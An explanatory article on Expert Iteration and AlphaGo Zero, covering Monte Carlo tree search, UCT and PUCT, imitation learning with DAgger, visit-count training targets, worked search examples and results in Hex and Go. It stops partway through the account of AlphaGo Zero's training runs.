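# Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero: training a neural network on the results of its own tree search

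## Games, tree search and learning by imitation

Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero, both introduced in 2017, teach a program to play a board game by repeating two steps. First, a tree search guided by a neural network looks ahead through possible continuations and picks strong moves in many positions. The network then trains to predict those moves, so it guides the next round of search better and makes it stronger.

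*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced Expert Iteration and tested it on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, each trying to connect a pair of opposite edges. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind independently developed the same method and used it to build the Go program AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. Neither program learned from records of human games.

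In chess and Go, the players alternate, nothing is hidden, chance plays no part, and a win for one side is a loss for the other. The games are hard because of their size. In *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, Plaat (2020) gives the number of available moves in a Go position as about 200, compared with 35 in chess, and the length of a game as about 250 moves, compared with 80. No program can examine every continuation, so it has to choose which ones to examine.

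### Positions, policies and values

A state is a position in the game, including whose turn it is, and a move leads from one state to another. A policy is a rule that gives each legal move in a position a probability. A strong player's policy puts nearly all the probability on a few good moves, while a beginner's spreads it widely. The value of a position is the expected final result from there, on a scale from -1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win) for the player to move. In a game without draws, a value of 0.5 means winning three games in four. Value depends on how both sides play afterwards, so it is always defined for a particular policy. The value of a move is the expected result of making that move and following the policy from then on.

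A policy network is a neural network that takes a position as input and outputs a probability for each move. A value network takes the same input and outputs one number, its estimate of the position's value. DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had both kinds of network.

A network of this sort produces its output in a single pass, without looking ahead. This is fast, but whether a move works often depends on one exact sequence of replies, and finding that sequence requires search.

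### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, or MCTS, grows a tree of future positions with the current position at its root. The plain version needs only the rules of the game. It runs many simulations, each of which is one pass down the tree and back up, in four phases:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program walks down the tree, choosing a move at each position by a rule that weighs past results against the need to try neglected moves. It stops when a move leads to a position that is not yet in the tree.
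2. Expansion. The program adds that position to the tree.
3. Rollout. From the new position the program plays random moves for both sides until the game ends, and notes who won. The positions it passes through on the way do not join the tree.
4. Backup. The program carries the result back along the path to the root. At every position and move on the path it raises the visit count by one and adds the result to a running total.

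When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits rather than the one with the best average result. A high average may come from a few lucky rollouts, whereas a move only collects many visits if its results stay good as the search continues.

The selection rule does most of the work. The usual one is UCT, short for "upper confidence bounds applied to trees", which Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, proposed in 2006. In each position s the program takes the move a with the highest score:

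UCT(s, a) = r(s, a) / n(s, a) + c · √( log n(s) / n(s, a) )

Here n(s) is the number of simulations that have passed through the position, n(s, a) is the number that went on to take the move, r(s, a) is the sum of their results for the player who makes the move, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term is the move's average result so far, which steers the search towards moves that have done well. The second term is a bonus for less-tried moves, which shrinks each time the search tries the move and grows slowly while it tries others. At the opponent's positions the program reverses the sign of the results, so the search there favors moves that look best for the opponent.

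Plaat works through a small example, with a win scored as 1, a loss as 0, and c set to 1. Two moves, a and b, have had one simulation each; a won and b lost. Their scores are 1 + √(log 2) = 1.83 and √(log 2) = 0.83, so the next simulation goes to a. If a wins again, its score falls to 1 + √(log 3 / 2) = 1.74, while b's rises to √(log 3) = 1.05. The gap has narrowed even though a has never lost. If a keeps winning, b's score overtakes a's after ten simulations in total, and the eleventh goes to b. With a larger c, b is tried again sooner. Plaat recommends a low c for small searches and a higher one for large searches.

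Kocsis and Szepesvári took the idea from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must find the best one without wasting too many coins on the others. UCT treats every position in the tree as a separate bandit. Because the bonus ensures that every move keeps being tried, they could prove that the chance of picking a wrong move at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows.

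The practical value of that guarantee depends on how quickly the search converges. On artificial game trees, Kocsis and Szepesvári found that the number of simulations UCT needed to settle on the right move grew roughly as B^(D/2), where B is the number of moves per position and D the length of the game. If Go behaved similarly, UCT would need something like 200^125 simulations, so in practice it has to play well after only a few thousand. With MCTS, Go programs improved from middling to strong amateur level within a few years, but on the full-size board they then stalled well short of professionals.

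Plain MCTS starts each search with no information about which moves are plausible, and it judges positions crudely, using random rollouts. It also has no training phase, as Kartal, Hernandez-Leal and Taylor (2018) point out in *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search as a Demonstrator within Asynchronous Deep RL*, so nothing it works out in one game helps it in the next. A neural network, by contrast, is slow to train but very quick to use afterwards, which makes it appealing to train one to copy the search.

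### Learning from a teacher

Copying of this kind is called imitation learning. The teacher, here the slow, strong player, is called the expert, and the student, here the fast network, is called the apprentice. The simplest method is to record the positions the expert faces and the moves it makes, then train the apprentice to predict the expert's move from the position.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain why this method can fail badly. The apprentice learns from positions that the expert reached, but in play it reaches positions through its own moves. One mistake can take it to a position the expert would never have reached, where it has no examples to learn from and is likely to make another mistake. If the apprentice errs with probability ε on the expert's positions, and each move carries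 a penalty between 0 and 1, its total penalty over T moves can exceed the expert's by as much as T²ε. For a game of 100 moves and an error rate of 1%, that is 100, equal to the maximum penalty on every move.

Their remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The expert plays first, and the apprentice trains on its moves. Then the apprentice plays, and the expert labels every position it reaches with the move the expert would have made. The apprentice retrains on the old and new examples together, and the cycle repeats. In early rounds the expert may also play some of the moves, because a very weak apprentice reaches positions that later apprentices won't.

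With DAgger the extra cost grows roughly as uTε, where ε is the error rate on positions the apprentice itself visits and u is the most that one wrong move can add to the total cost if the expert plays on from there. If u is 1, the extra cost in the 100-move example is about 1, compared with up to 100 for plain copying. If one mistake can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears. Researchers still use the method, and *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) examines it for agents that run on large language models.

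DAgger needs a teacher that can label any position on request, tens of thousands of times. This is hard for a person but easy for a search program. Anthony and colleagues used DAgger to train a Hex network to imitate plain MCTS with 10,000 simulations per move. The network then won 87 of 162 games against that MCTS without using any search itself.

The network matched its teacher and was far quicker, which is a good result for imitation, but 87 wins out of 162 is too close to half to call it stronger. Imitation normally stops at about this point. DAgger's guarantee likewise only bounds how much worse than the expert the apprentice will be. According to the survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), the aim is to replicate the expert's behaviour, not in general to surpass it. A student may come out slightly ahead of an erratic teacher, because training on many examples averages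 away some random slips, but it will still learn the teacher's systematic mistakes. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this limit a "ceiling", as do Silver and colleagues when they explain why they did not want to train on expert data.

A network trained to imitate a search program may not play as well as the program it copies. When Guo and colleagues trained a network to imitate a search program on Atari video games in 2014, the network performed well below the search.

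### Getting better without a teacher

Policy iteration is an old procedure in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions, and it needs no teacher. It alternates two steps. Evaluation works out how good each move is if the player follows the current policy afterwards. Improvement builds a new policy that takes the best-scoring move in every position. The new policy is at least as good as the old one, because switching to a better move once and then following the old policy cannot hurt, and the same argument applies at each later position.

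With exact calculations, the policy keeps improving until it is optimal, but this requires a table of every position, which is infeasible for Go. Approximate versions lose this guarantee, but they often do well anyway because each round can change the policy substantially.

Lagoudakis and Parr (2003), in *Reinforcement Learning as Classification*, showed how to do the improvement step with an ordinary classifier, a program that learns to assign labels from examples. They set out the algorithm in a short companion paper, *Approximate Policy Iteration using Large-Margin Classifiers*. The algorithm samples a set of states and tries every available action in each one, following the current policy afterwards. It repeats this many times to average out luck. If a statistical test shows that one action is clearly best, that action becomes a positive example and the others become negative ones. If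 the test can only identify clearly bad actions, those still become negative examples, and if all the actions look alike, the state contributes no examples. The classifier trained on these examples becomes the next policy.

Lagoudakis and Parr tested their method on two physical problems rather than games. In the first, the program had to keep a pendulum upright. Starting from random behaviour and using rollouts from about 200 states, it learned to do this in one or two rounds. In the second, it had to balance a bicycle and ride it to a target a kilometre away. This took about 5,000 states when they were sampled uniformly, but as few as 1,000 when they were drawn from the states that the improved policy would visit. Several years later, DAgger also trained on the states that the learner's own policy visits.

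Silver and colleagues describe classification-based reinforcement learning as a precursor of AlphaGo Zero's policy training. The main difference is the search. Lagoudakis and Parr's rollouts compare the options for one move and then follow the old policy, so each round improves on that policy with only one move of search. MCTS keeps choosing moves for both sides throughout its tree. Anthony and colleagues note that it finds stronger plans than simple rollouts do, which gives the learner a better example to copy.

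### A teacher made from the student

Learning by imitation is fast but requires a good teacher, and a program that starts from only the rules of Hex or Go has none. Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero make a teacher by letting a tree search consult the network being trained. The search plays better than the network alone, so the network can improve by imitating it, and the improved network then makes the search stronger. In any single round, the teacher's strength still limits what the network can learn, but that limit rises between rounds. Anthony and colleagues point out that the version of their algorithm that keeps all its data becomes DAgger if the step that strengthens the expert is removed. The method therefore depends on the search being stronger than the network that guides it.

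Searching many positions takes far longer than training on them, and methods differ in how they schedule the two. In an alternating scheme, which Kartal and colleagues call sequential, a batch of searches finishes before the network trains on it. In an overlapping scheme, search and training run in parallel on separate hardware or processes, as in AlphaGo Zero, whose network trains on recent games while the program plays new ones. In a simultaneous scheme, there is no separate stage for collecting expert data, because search feeds the learner directly or learning happens inside the search. In Kartal and colleagues' own method, for example, one of several parallel workers picks its moves by plain MCTS, and the network learns to imitate that worker while also learning from the rewards.

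## Expert Iteration, step by step

Anthony and colleagues use two players throughout training. The apprentice is a fast neural network, and the expert is a slower tree search that uses that network. Training starts with an initial apprentice and the expert built from it, then repeats four steps.

1. Sample positions. The apprentice plays games against itself, and the program picks positions from those games.
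2. Label the positions. The expert runs a full search from each one, and the program stores the search's recommendation.
3. Train a new apprentice to predict the recommendation from the position.
4. Rebuild the expert. The program swaps the new network into the search in place of the old one.

The positions come from the apprentice's own games because the apprentice needs only one network evaluation per move, whereas the expert in the Hex experiments ran 10,000 simulations. These games also contain the kinds of positions the apprentice will have to handle later, which is the reasoning behind DAgger. Anthony and colleagues took only one position from each game, because neighbouring positions differ by a single stone and a dataset full of near-copies is less useful than its size suggests.

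Step 2 takes most of the computing. In step 3, the basic, or batch, version trains only on the latest positions, while the online versions also train on older ones. Step 4 takes almost no work because only the network changes.

The three inventors' blog post, *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning*, compares the loop to the way people study chess. A player analyses positions slowly, which improves the intuition she relies on in blitz games, where she has little time to think. Better intuition then helps her choose which lines to analyse.

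Any search that can use a fast policy could serve as the expert, not only MCTS. *Dual Policy Iteration* (Sun, Gordon and colleagues, 2018) treats the whole family of such methods as one optimisation problem that alternates between improving a fast policy and a slow one, and extends the theory of approximate policy iteration to cover their convergence.

### How much a round gains

The gap in strength between the expert and the apprentice inside it sets the most that a new apprentice can gain by copying. How closely the new apprentice then approaches the expert decides how much of that gain it gets. Suppose that search adds 400 Elo points to a network, and the next network recovers a quarter of them. The round is then worth 100 points. (Elo is a rating scale from chess, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.)

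In practice, there is a trade-off between the two quantities. A longer search widens the gap but labels fewer positions per hour. A larger network may copy the expert more accurately, but it slows every simulation. Anthony and colleagues therefore advise choosing the expert and the apprentice together.

A follow-up paper, *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019), measured how much search improves on the network alone. It compared several networks for 9×9 Hex, each playing without search, with an MCTS that used the same network and 800 simulations per move. For a network trained on data from the 2017 experiments, the search was 462 Elo stronger. In another training run, its lead was 481 Elo near the start, 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end. As the network improves, the search finds fewer mistakes to correct, so the network has less to learn in later rounds.

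The same researchers tested whether a stronger expert makes a stronger apprentice by running the loop with three different searches. The first was MCTS. The second was plain Monte Carlo search, which chooses carefully only at the first move of each simulation and then plays the network's own moves, much as Lagoudakis and Parr's rollouts did. The third was policy gradient search, which grows no tree and instead adjusts a copy of the network while it searches. With the same network, MCTS played on average about 20 points stronger than policy gradient search, which played about 65 points stronger than plain Monte Carlo search. After training, the apprentices ranked in the same order, and the differences had compounded from round to round. The researchers later found that they had tuned policy gradient search poorly for this run, so its result may be too low.

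### What the apprentice learns to predict

A finished search offers more than one thing to copy. The simplest is the move it chose, which is the target Guo and colleagues used on Atari games. Anthony and colleagues proposed copying the visit counts instead, that is, the share of simulations that went to each move. The loss is the number that training tries to make small, and for a position s the two versions are:

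Chosen-move loss = −log π(a\*|s)

Visit-count loss = −Σₐ [n(s, a) / n(s)] · log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability the network assigns to move a, n(s) is the number of simulations in the search, n(s, a) is the number that began with move a, and a\* is the move with the most simulations.

The difference shows up when the network gets a move wrong. For example, a position might have three legal moves, A, B and C, where the search chose A but the network gives A a probability of 10%, B 85% and C 5%. The table compares a close decision with a clear one. A visit-count loss cannot reach zero when the search has spread its visits across several moves, so the last column shows how far the loss is above its minimum.

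| Decision | Visits to A, B and C | Chosen-move loss | Visit-count loss above its minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 5,000, 4,800 and 200 | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| Clear | 9,800, 150 and 50 | 2.30 | 2.16 |

Both mistakes get the same penalty with the chosen-move target. With the visit-count target, the mistake in the close position gets about a quarter as much, so training gives more weight to positions where the choice matters.

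Anthony and colleagues give a further reason that applies only inside the loop, where the next expert will use the network's probabilities for every legal move, including moves that the present expert never plays. The chosen-move target assigns zero probability to both a close second choice and a blunder, while visit counts give the close second choice a higher probability.

To compare the two targets, they trained one network on the search's chosen moves and another on its visit counts, using the same 100,000 positions labelled by plain MCTS. The chosen-move network failed to predict the search's move in 47.0% of positions and the visit-count network in 47.7%. The visit-count network was nevertheless 50 ± 13 Elo stronger in play, enough to win about 57% of games. This fits the argument about serious and minor mistakes, although the result comes from one game and one board size.

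*Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) expresses both targets with a single formula. It raises each visit count to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and divides by the sum of the results. At T = 1 this gives the visit-count distribution, and as T approaches 0 all the weight shifts to the chosen move.

The better target depends on the problem. *Single-Agent Optimization Through Policy Iteration Using Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2020) uses a single move as the target for problems with one player. With no opponent, the player can repeat any result the search has reached, so the network learns the move with the best result so far, however rarely the search tried it. Against an opponent, a high average from a few simulations may be unreliable.

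Visit counts also include exploratory visits, so a network trained on them learns to play doubtful moves some of the time. In *Learning Policies from Self-Play with Policy Gradients and MCTS Value Estimates*, Soemers, Piette and colleagues (2019) instead trained policies on the search's estimates of each move's value. Across a variety of board games, these policies were at least as strong as those trained on visit counts, and in some games significantly stronger. The policies were weighted sums of interpretable features, so a deep network may behave differently.

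This matters most for a network that will play without search. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) call the visit counts "only a noisy proxy" for the best move in that setting. The Leela Chess Zero network they set out to improve learned from visit counts, and they still value its predictions as a guide to which moves are worth trying. The apprentice in Expert Iteration mainly serves this purpose, guiding a search towards plausible moves.

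### How the network guides the search

Anthony and colleagues bring the network into the search by adding a bonus to the UCT score of each move:

score(s, a) = UCT(s, a) + w · π(a|s) / (n(s, a) + 1)

The program evaluates the network once for each position it adds to the tree and stores the resulting move probabilities. A move's probability before any search is its prior, and w sets the weight given to the prior.

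The bonus shrinks with every visit. With w = 100, a move with a prior of 0.30 has a bonus of 3 after nine visits, which exceeds any possible average result because averages never exceed 1. After 999 visits, the bonus is only 0.03. The network therefore guides the early part of the search, but simulation results can outweigh its prior later.

Anthony and colleagues found by tuning that w = 100 worked well. This is close to the average number of simulations per move at the root, which is about 123 when 10,000 simulations are spread over 81 moves. They expected a value of about this size because the network had been trained on searches of 10,000 simulations. They also tuned how sharply the network's output concentrated on its top moves, because the best bonus might not be exactly proportional to the probability.

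On its own, the network from the DAgger experiment played about as well as plain MCTS. Combined with the search, it won 97% of games against plain MCTS with the same number of simulations. The search corrects mistakes the network makes when it picks moves without looking ahead, and the network keeps the search from wasting simulations on hopeless moves.

When Anthony and colleagues submitted the paper to a conference, a reviewer objected that equal simulations do not mean equal time, since the network evaluations slow the search down. The final version reports that the network made the search about two times slower, and that plain MCTS with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against its normal self. That is a lead of about 40 Elo points, while the 97% win rate with the network corresponds to about 600, so adding the network strengthens the search far more than using the same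 time for extra simulations.

### Whose games train the value network

A policy network narrows the search to fewer moves, and a value network makes it shallower by estimating the value of a new position directly instead of relying on random play to the end of the game. Anthony and colleagues averaged this estimate with the result of a rollout.

Values are always relative to a policy, so a value network has to learn from a particular player's games. Anthony and colleagues used the apprentice's games because generating enough expert games would have taken too much computation. The expert's games otherwise seem the more natural choice, since the expert will use the estimates. They estimated that a value network needs more than 100,000 independent results to avoid severe overfitting, which means fitting the training positions too closely to judge new ones well. Positions from the same game share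 one result, so each independent result takes a separate game. If 40 moves remain, the expert needs 400,000 simulations to produce one result, while the apprentice needs 40 network evaluations.

This saves computation but biases the estimates, because they reflect how the apprentice would finish the game. A position that wins only through a long, exact sequence of moves will be rated lower than it should be for the expert. The bias shrinks as the apprentice's play gets closer to the expert's. DeepMind had much more hardware, so it could train AlphaGo Zero on the results of games played by the search itself.

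For the value network, Anthony and colleagues express the value V(s) as a probability of winning, between 0 and 1, rather than on the scale from -1 to +1. If z is 1 when the player to move went on to win and 0 otherwise, the loss is:

Value loss = −z · log V(s) − (1 − z) · log(1 − V(s))

The value loss is large when a confident estimate is wrong. If V(s) is 0.9 and the player loses the game, the value loss is 2.30, compared with 0.69 for an estimate of 0.5. One network produces both the policy and the value from shared layers, and training minimises the sum of the visit-count loss and the value loss. Sharing the layers speeds up the search and helps the value estimates generalise.

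### The comparison with REINFORCE

Anthony and colleagues tested the loop on 9×9 Hex against REINFORCE, a method that learns from game results without any search. Williams introduced it in 1992, and DeepMind used it in the original AlphaGo to strengthen a network that had first learned to imitate human players. The network plays a game against a copy of itself, and the program then adjusts its weights θ:

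θ ← θ + α · z · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ)

In this formula, z is +1 for a win and -1 for a loss, α is a small step size, and the sum runs over the player's moves. The update makes each of these moves slightly more probable after a win and slightly less probable after a loss. Even a blunder becomes more probable if the player wins, and only averaging over many games separates it from the good moves. Another weakness, which Miłosz and colleagues point out, is that such methods learn only about moves the network tries, so a good move whose probability has fallen to zero stays at zero.

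Both methods started from the same network, which had learned to match plain MCTS. Anthony and colleagues left out the value network to keep the comparison fair. They ran each method five times and plotted playing strength against computation, measured by the number of network evaluations, including those made during searches.

Expert Iteration learned faster and produced stronger networks. The networks' strength rose in every round, with little variation between runs, and the online versions did better than the batch version. The networks were still improving when training stopped, so the experiment compares learning speed rather than final strength.

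The inventors' blog post offers an explanation. MCTS chooses a move after searching for good replies to it, so the move should hold up against many opponents. REINFORCE strengthens a move if it beats one opponent, a copy of the current network. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not test it separately, because the two methods also differ in how they assign credit to individual moves.

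### Adding a value network, and the matches with MoHex

In a longer run on many machines, Anthony and colleagues first trained a policy network alone until they had about 550,000 positions. The latest apprentice then played each of these positions to the end of the game, and they trained a combined policy and value network on the data with these results added. They continued with this network for about 7.4 million more positions. As a control, they also continued the policy-only run for the same length of time.

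The run with the value network ended well ahead of the run without it. Its expert improved first, and its apprentices improved soon after. Later apprentices, playing without search, also comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. Networks trained by plain imitation rarely surpass the experts they imitate.

The final test was against MoHex, versions of which had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. MoHex also uses MCTS, but it has a great deal of Hex knowledge built in, including a procedure that proves certain moves inferior and removes them from the search. The Expert Iteration program had only the rules built in. It played against three settings of MoHex 1.0, using 10,000 simulations per move in every match.

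| MoHex 1.0 setting | Games won by Expert Iteration |
|---|---|
| 10,000 simulations per move | 75.3% |
| 100,000 simulations per move | 59.3% |
| 4 seconds per move, with its endgame solver running in parallel | 55.6% |

MoHex was about 50% faster for the same number of simulations, so it had a little less time than its opponent in the top row's match. In the other two matches, MoHex took more than six times as long per move as the Expert Iteration program and still lost. The last match was close, with the Expert Iteration program winning 55.6% of the games. If that match had 162 games, like the earlier one between the DAgger network and plain MCTS, 55.6% is 90 wins, and a player of equal strength would win at least that many by luck about one time in eleven.

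Anthony and colleagues add two caveats. They tested only on a 9×9 board, which is smaller than tournament boards. They also played against the newest MoHex they could obtain, although a stronger version, MoHex 2.0, already existed.

In the 2019 follow-up, a program trained with policy gradient search, starting from only the rules, beat MoHex 2.0 on the small board by 375 games to 273. It used 800 simulations per move, while MoHex 2.0 used 10,000.

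Board size matters more, because perfect play on 9×9 Hex has turned out to be easy to achieve. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used AlphaZero, the general version of AlphaGo Zero, to reach it in just under three hours on a single graphics card. On boards from 3×3 to 9×9, he found that the computing needed for perfect play rises about sevenfold with each extra row. If that trend continued, 13×13 would need about 2,400 times as much computing as 9×9.

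Specialised neural networks have since become the standard in Hex too. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) used KataHex, a neural-network engine built for Hex, as its reference opponent on the 13×13 board, and the general-purpose programs it tested lost every game to KataHex.

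## AlphaGo Zero, step by step

AlphaGo Zero runs the loop on the full 19×19 Go board. Its predecessor, AlphaGo, also combined neural networks with tree search, but it needed human games to start training, and its first version did not train its networks on the results of the search.

### What AlphaGo Zero removed

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained the first AlphaGo in stages. A policy network learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server, and reached an accuracy of 57%. A much simpler policy for rollouts learned the same task. It was right only 24% of the time, but it took 2 microseconds to pick a move instead of 3 milliseconds. A copy of the first network then trained with REINFORCE in games against its own earlier versions, until it beat the original in more than 80% of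 games. Finally, the copy played 30 million games against itself, and a separate value network learned to predict the winner from one position in each game. An earlier attempt to train the value network on every position from human games had failed because the network memorised the results, with an error of 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones.

During play, the search took its priors from the network trained to imitate people. It scored each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout, and this average won at least 95% of games against versions that used only one of the two. The imitation network guided the search better than the stronger copy trained with REINFORCE, presumably because people consider several promising moves, while REINFORCE training favors a single one.

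AlphaGo Zero uses no human games or rollouts, and it has one network instead of two. It also drops the hand-designed features that earlier versions received as input (Silver and Hassabis, 2017, *AlphaGo Zero*). It still has built-in knowledge of the rules, the scoring method, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position does not change its value.

AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol, was an intermediate step toward AlphaGo Zero. DeepMind trained its value network on fast games that the whole program, including search, played against itself, and repeated this several times. AlphaGo Zero also trains the policy on the search results, and it starts from a random network.

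### One network with two outputs

The input is a stack of 17 grids, each the size of the board. Eight mark the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it, and eight do the same for the opponent. The last shows whether Black or White is to move. The network needs the history because Go forbids certain repetitions, and it needs the colour because White receives extra points for moving second. The network outputs 362 move probabilities p, one for each point on the board and one for passing, and a value v between -1 and +1.

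The network has 20 residual blocks between its input and output, or 40 in the larger version. A residual block adds a correction to the data it receives instead of replacing it, which makes networks with many layers easier to train.

Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same self-play games to measure what the new design contributed. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's older type of layer with residual blocks added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks added about 600 more, although it made the move predictions slightly less accurate. The merged network needs less computation per position, and training the shared layers on both tasks keeps them from overfitting to either one.

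### The search

Each move in the search tree, which the paper calls an edge, carries four numbers:

- N(s, a), the number of simulations that have taken move a from position s
- W(s, a), the sum of their results
- Q(s, a) = W(s, a) / N(s, a), the average result
- P(s, a), the prior from the network

A simulation starts at the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest score under a rule called PUCT, a version of UCT that includes a predictor, here the network's prior:

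score(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The sum runs over all the moves from the position, so it counts the simulations that have already chosen a move there. The second term is the exploration bonus, which is proportional to the prior. As in UCT, a move's bonus shrinks as the search visits that move and grows as it visits others. Here it grows with the square root of the total, so a search that runs long enough will try even a move with a small prior. Expert Iteration added its network bonus to the ordinary UCT score, whereas in PUCT the prior multiplies the only exploration term.

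When a simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program rotates or reflects the position at random and gives it to the network. The program stores the network's move probabilities as priors on the new edges and sets their other statistics to zero. It uses the network's value v in place of a rollout result. If the game has ended, it uses the result under the rules instead.

The program then carries the value back up the path as plain MCTS does, updating N and W on every edge and flipping the sign from one level to the next. Several simulations run at once, and each temporarily records a loss along its path so that the others explore elsewhere. After a move, the program keeps the part of the tree below that move for the next search.

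Silver and colleagues did not publish the constant c. They tuned the search settings automatically, using a network from a preliminary run. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) had to find their own value for *ELF OpenGo*, Facebook's open-source reimplementation, and report that 1.5 clearly beat 0.5 and 5.0 in shortened training runs. Braun (2026) also used 1.5 in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*.

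### A search by hand

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For simplicity, every simulation returns -0.2 through A, +0.4 through B and 0.0 through C, from the point of view of the player to move. The constant c is 1, and Q is 0 for an unvisited move. The table shows each move's score before each of eight simulations.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move taken | Visits to A, B, C afterwards |
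|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | A | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | B | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.14 | B | 1, 2, 0 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.17 | B | 1, 3, 0 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.20 | B | 1, 4, 0 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.22 | B | 1, 5, 0 |
| 7 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.24 | A | 2, 5, 0 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.26 | B | 2, 6, 0 |

Before the first simulation there are no visits, so every bonus is zero and the moves tie. The search picks A because it has the highest prior. In the second row, A scores -0.2 + 0.6 · √1 / 2 = 0.10, while B scores 0 + 0.3 · √1 / 1 = 0.30, so the search picks B. B returns a good result, and the search picks it for the next four simulations too. A's bonus grows in the meantime, until the search picks A again at simulation 7.

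The visit shares of 0.25 for A, 0.75 for B and 0 for C become the training target. The network's prior for A was twice its prior for B, but the target gives B three times the probability of A. C was never visited, even though its value of 0.0 is better than A's -0.2, because its prior was too low. If the search continued with the same values, C would get its first visit at simulation 24. Visit counts from a short search therefore still reflect the network's prior probabilities.

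Starting unvisited moves at Q = 0 also makes the search spread out when every move it has tried is losing badly, because an untried move at 0 looks better. In a winning position, untried moves look worse than those already tried, so the search stays narrow. Braun instead starts unvisited moves from a reduced estimate of the parent position's value. His formula also counts at least one visit under the square root, which removes the tie at the first simulation.

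Lowering the temperature τ in the formula described earlier sharpens the visit shares. In the example, A and B get 0.25 and 0.75 at τ = 1, and 0.1 and 0.9 at τ = 0.5.

### From games to training examples

The program plays both sides of each game and runs 1,600 simulations for every move. For the first 30 moves it draws its move at random in proportion to the visit counts (τ = 1), so that the games differ. After that it plays the most-visited move (τ close to 0). A game ends when both sides pass, when one side resigns, or after 722 moves.

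Each position goes into the replay buffer with its search probabilities π and the result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and -1 otherwise. The paper does not make clear whether the stored probabilities also become sharper after move 30. Tian and colleagues kept τ = 1 for every stored target.

Training draws batches of 2,048 positions at random from the latest 500,000 games and adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

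l = (z − v)² − Σₐ π(a) · log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

Here π stands for the search's probabilities and p for the network's, whereas in the Expert Iteration formulas π was the network's policy. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second is the visit-count loss. The third is a small penalty on large weights, which discourages overfitting. Its constant c (0.0001) is different from the constant in PUCT.

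Suppose the network in the worked example rated the position at +0.1 and the player went on to win. The value term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The policy term is −0.25 · log 0.6 − 0.75 · log 0.3 = 1.03, of which 0.56 would remain even if the network matched the target exactly. The slope of the policy term with respect to each move's score, before the network converts scores to probabilities, is p − π. Training therefore pushes B's score up with a strength of 0.45, and pushes A's and C's scores down with strengths of 0.35 and 0.10.

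### Noise, resignation and the evaluator

A good move with a very low prior can stay hidden. The search ignores it, the visit counts record zero, and the network learns to give it an even lower prior. AlphaGo Zero breaks this cycle by mixing random noise into the priors at the root of each self-play search:

P(s, a) = 0.75 · p(a) + 0.25 · η(a)

The numbers η come from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Silver and colleagues set its parameter to 0.03, which concentrates most of the noise in an open Go position on a dozen or so moves. In the three-move example, a noise value of 0.8 for C would raise its prior from 0.1 to 0.275. The search would then try C early and drop it if the results were poor.

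Resignation saves computation in games that one side has clearly lost. The program resigns when the value of the current position and the value of the best move both fall below a threshold. If the threshold is too high, the program resigns some games it could still have won, and the network learns from those wrong results. To limit this, the program plays 10% of games to the end without resigning, measures how often a side that would have resigned goes on to win, and adjusts the threshold to keep that rate below 5%.

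Tian and colleagues had a related problem. Early in training, their network overrated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the games in the buffer became too similar. They fixed this by sampling equal numbers of Black wins and White wins.

The third safeguard is the evaluator. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network plays 400 games against the best network so far, with both sides using 1,600 simulations per move. The new network takes over generating self-play games only if it wins more than 55% of these games. A network no stronger than the current best would pass by luck about one time in fifty, but a network about 35 Elo points stronger would pass only about half the time. In the shorter of the two main runs, there were about 280,000 evaluation games, about 6% of the number of self-play games.

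The evaluator runs in parallel with self-play and training. DeepMind dropped it from AlphaZero.

### The two runs

Silver and colleagues published their results in *Nature* on 19 October 2017. In the first run, a network with 20 residual blocks started from random play and trained for about three days, on 4.9 million games. At three hours it focused greedily on capturing stones, as a human beginner would, and by 19 hours it was handling territory and the survival of groups. It learned late to read ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn almost at once.

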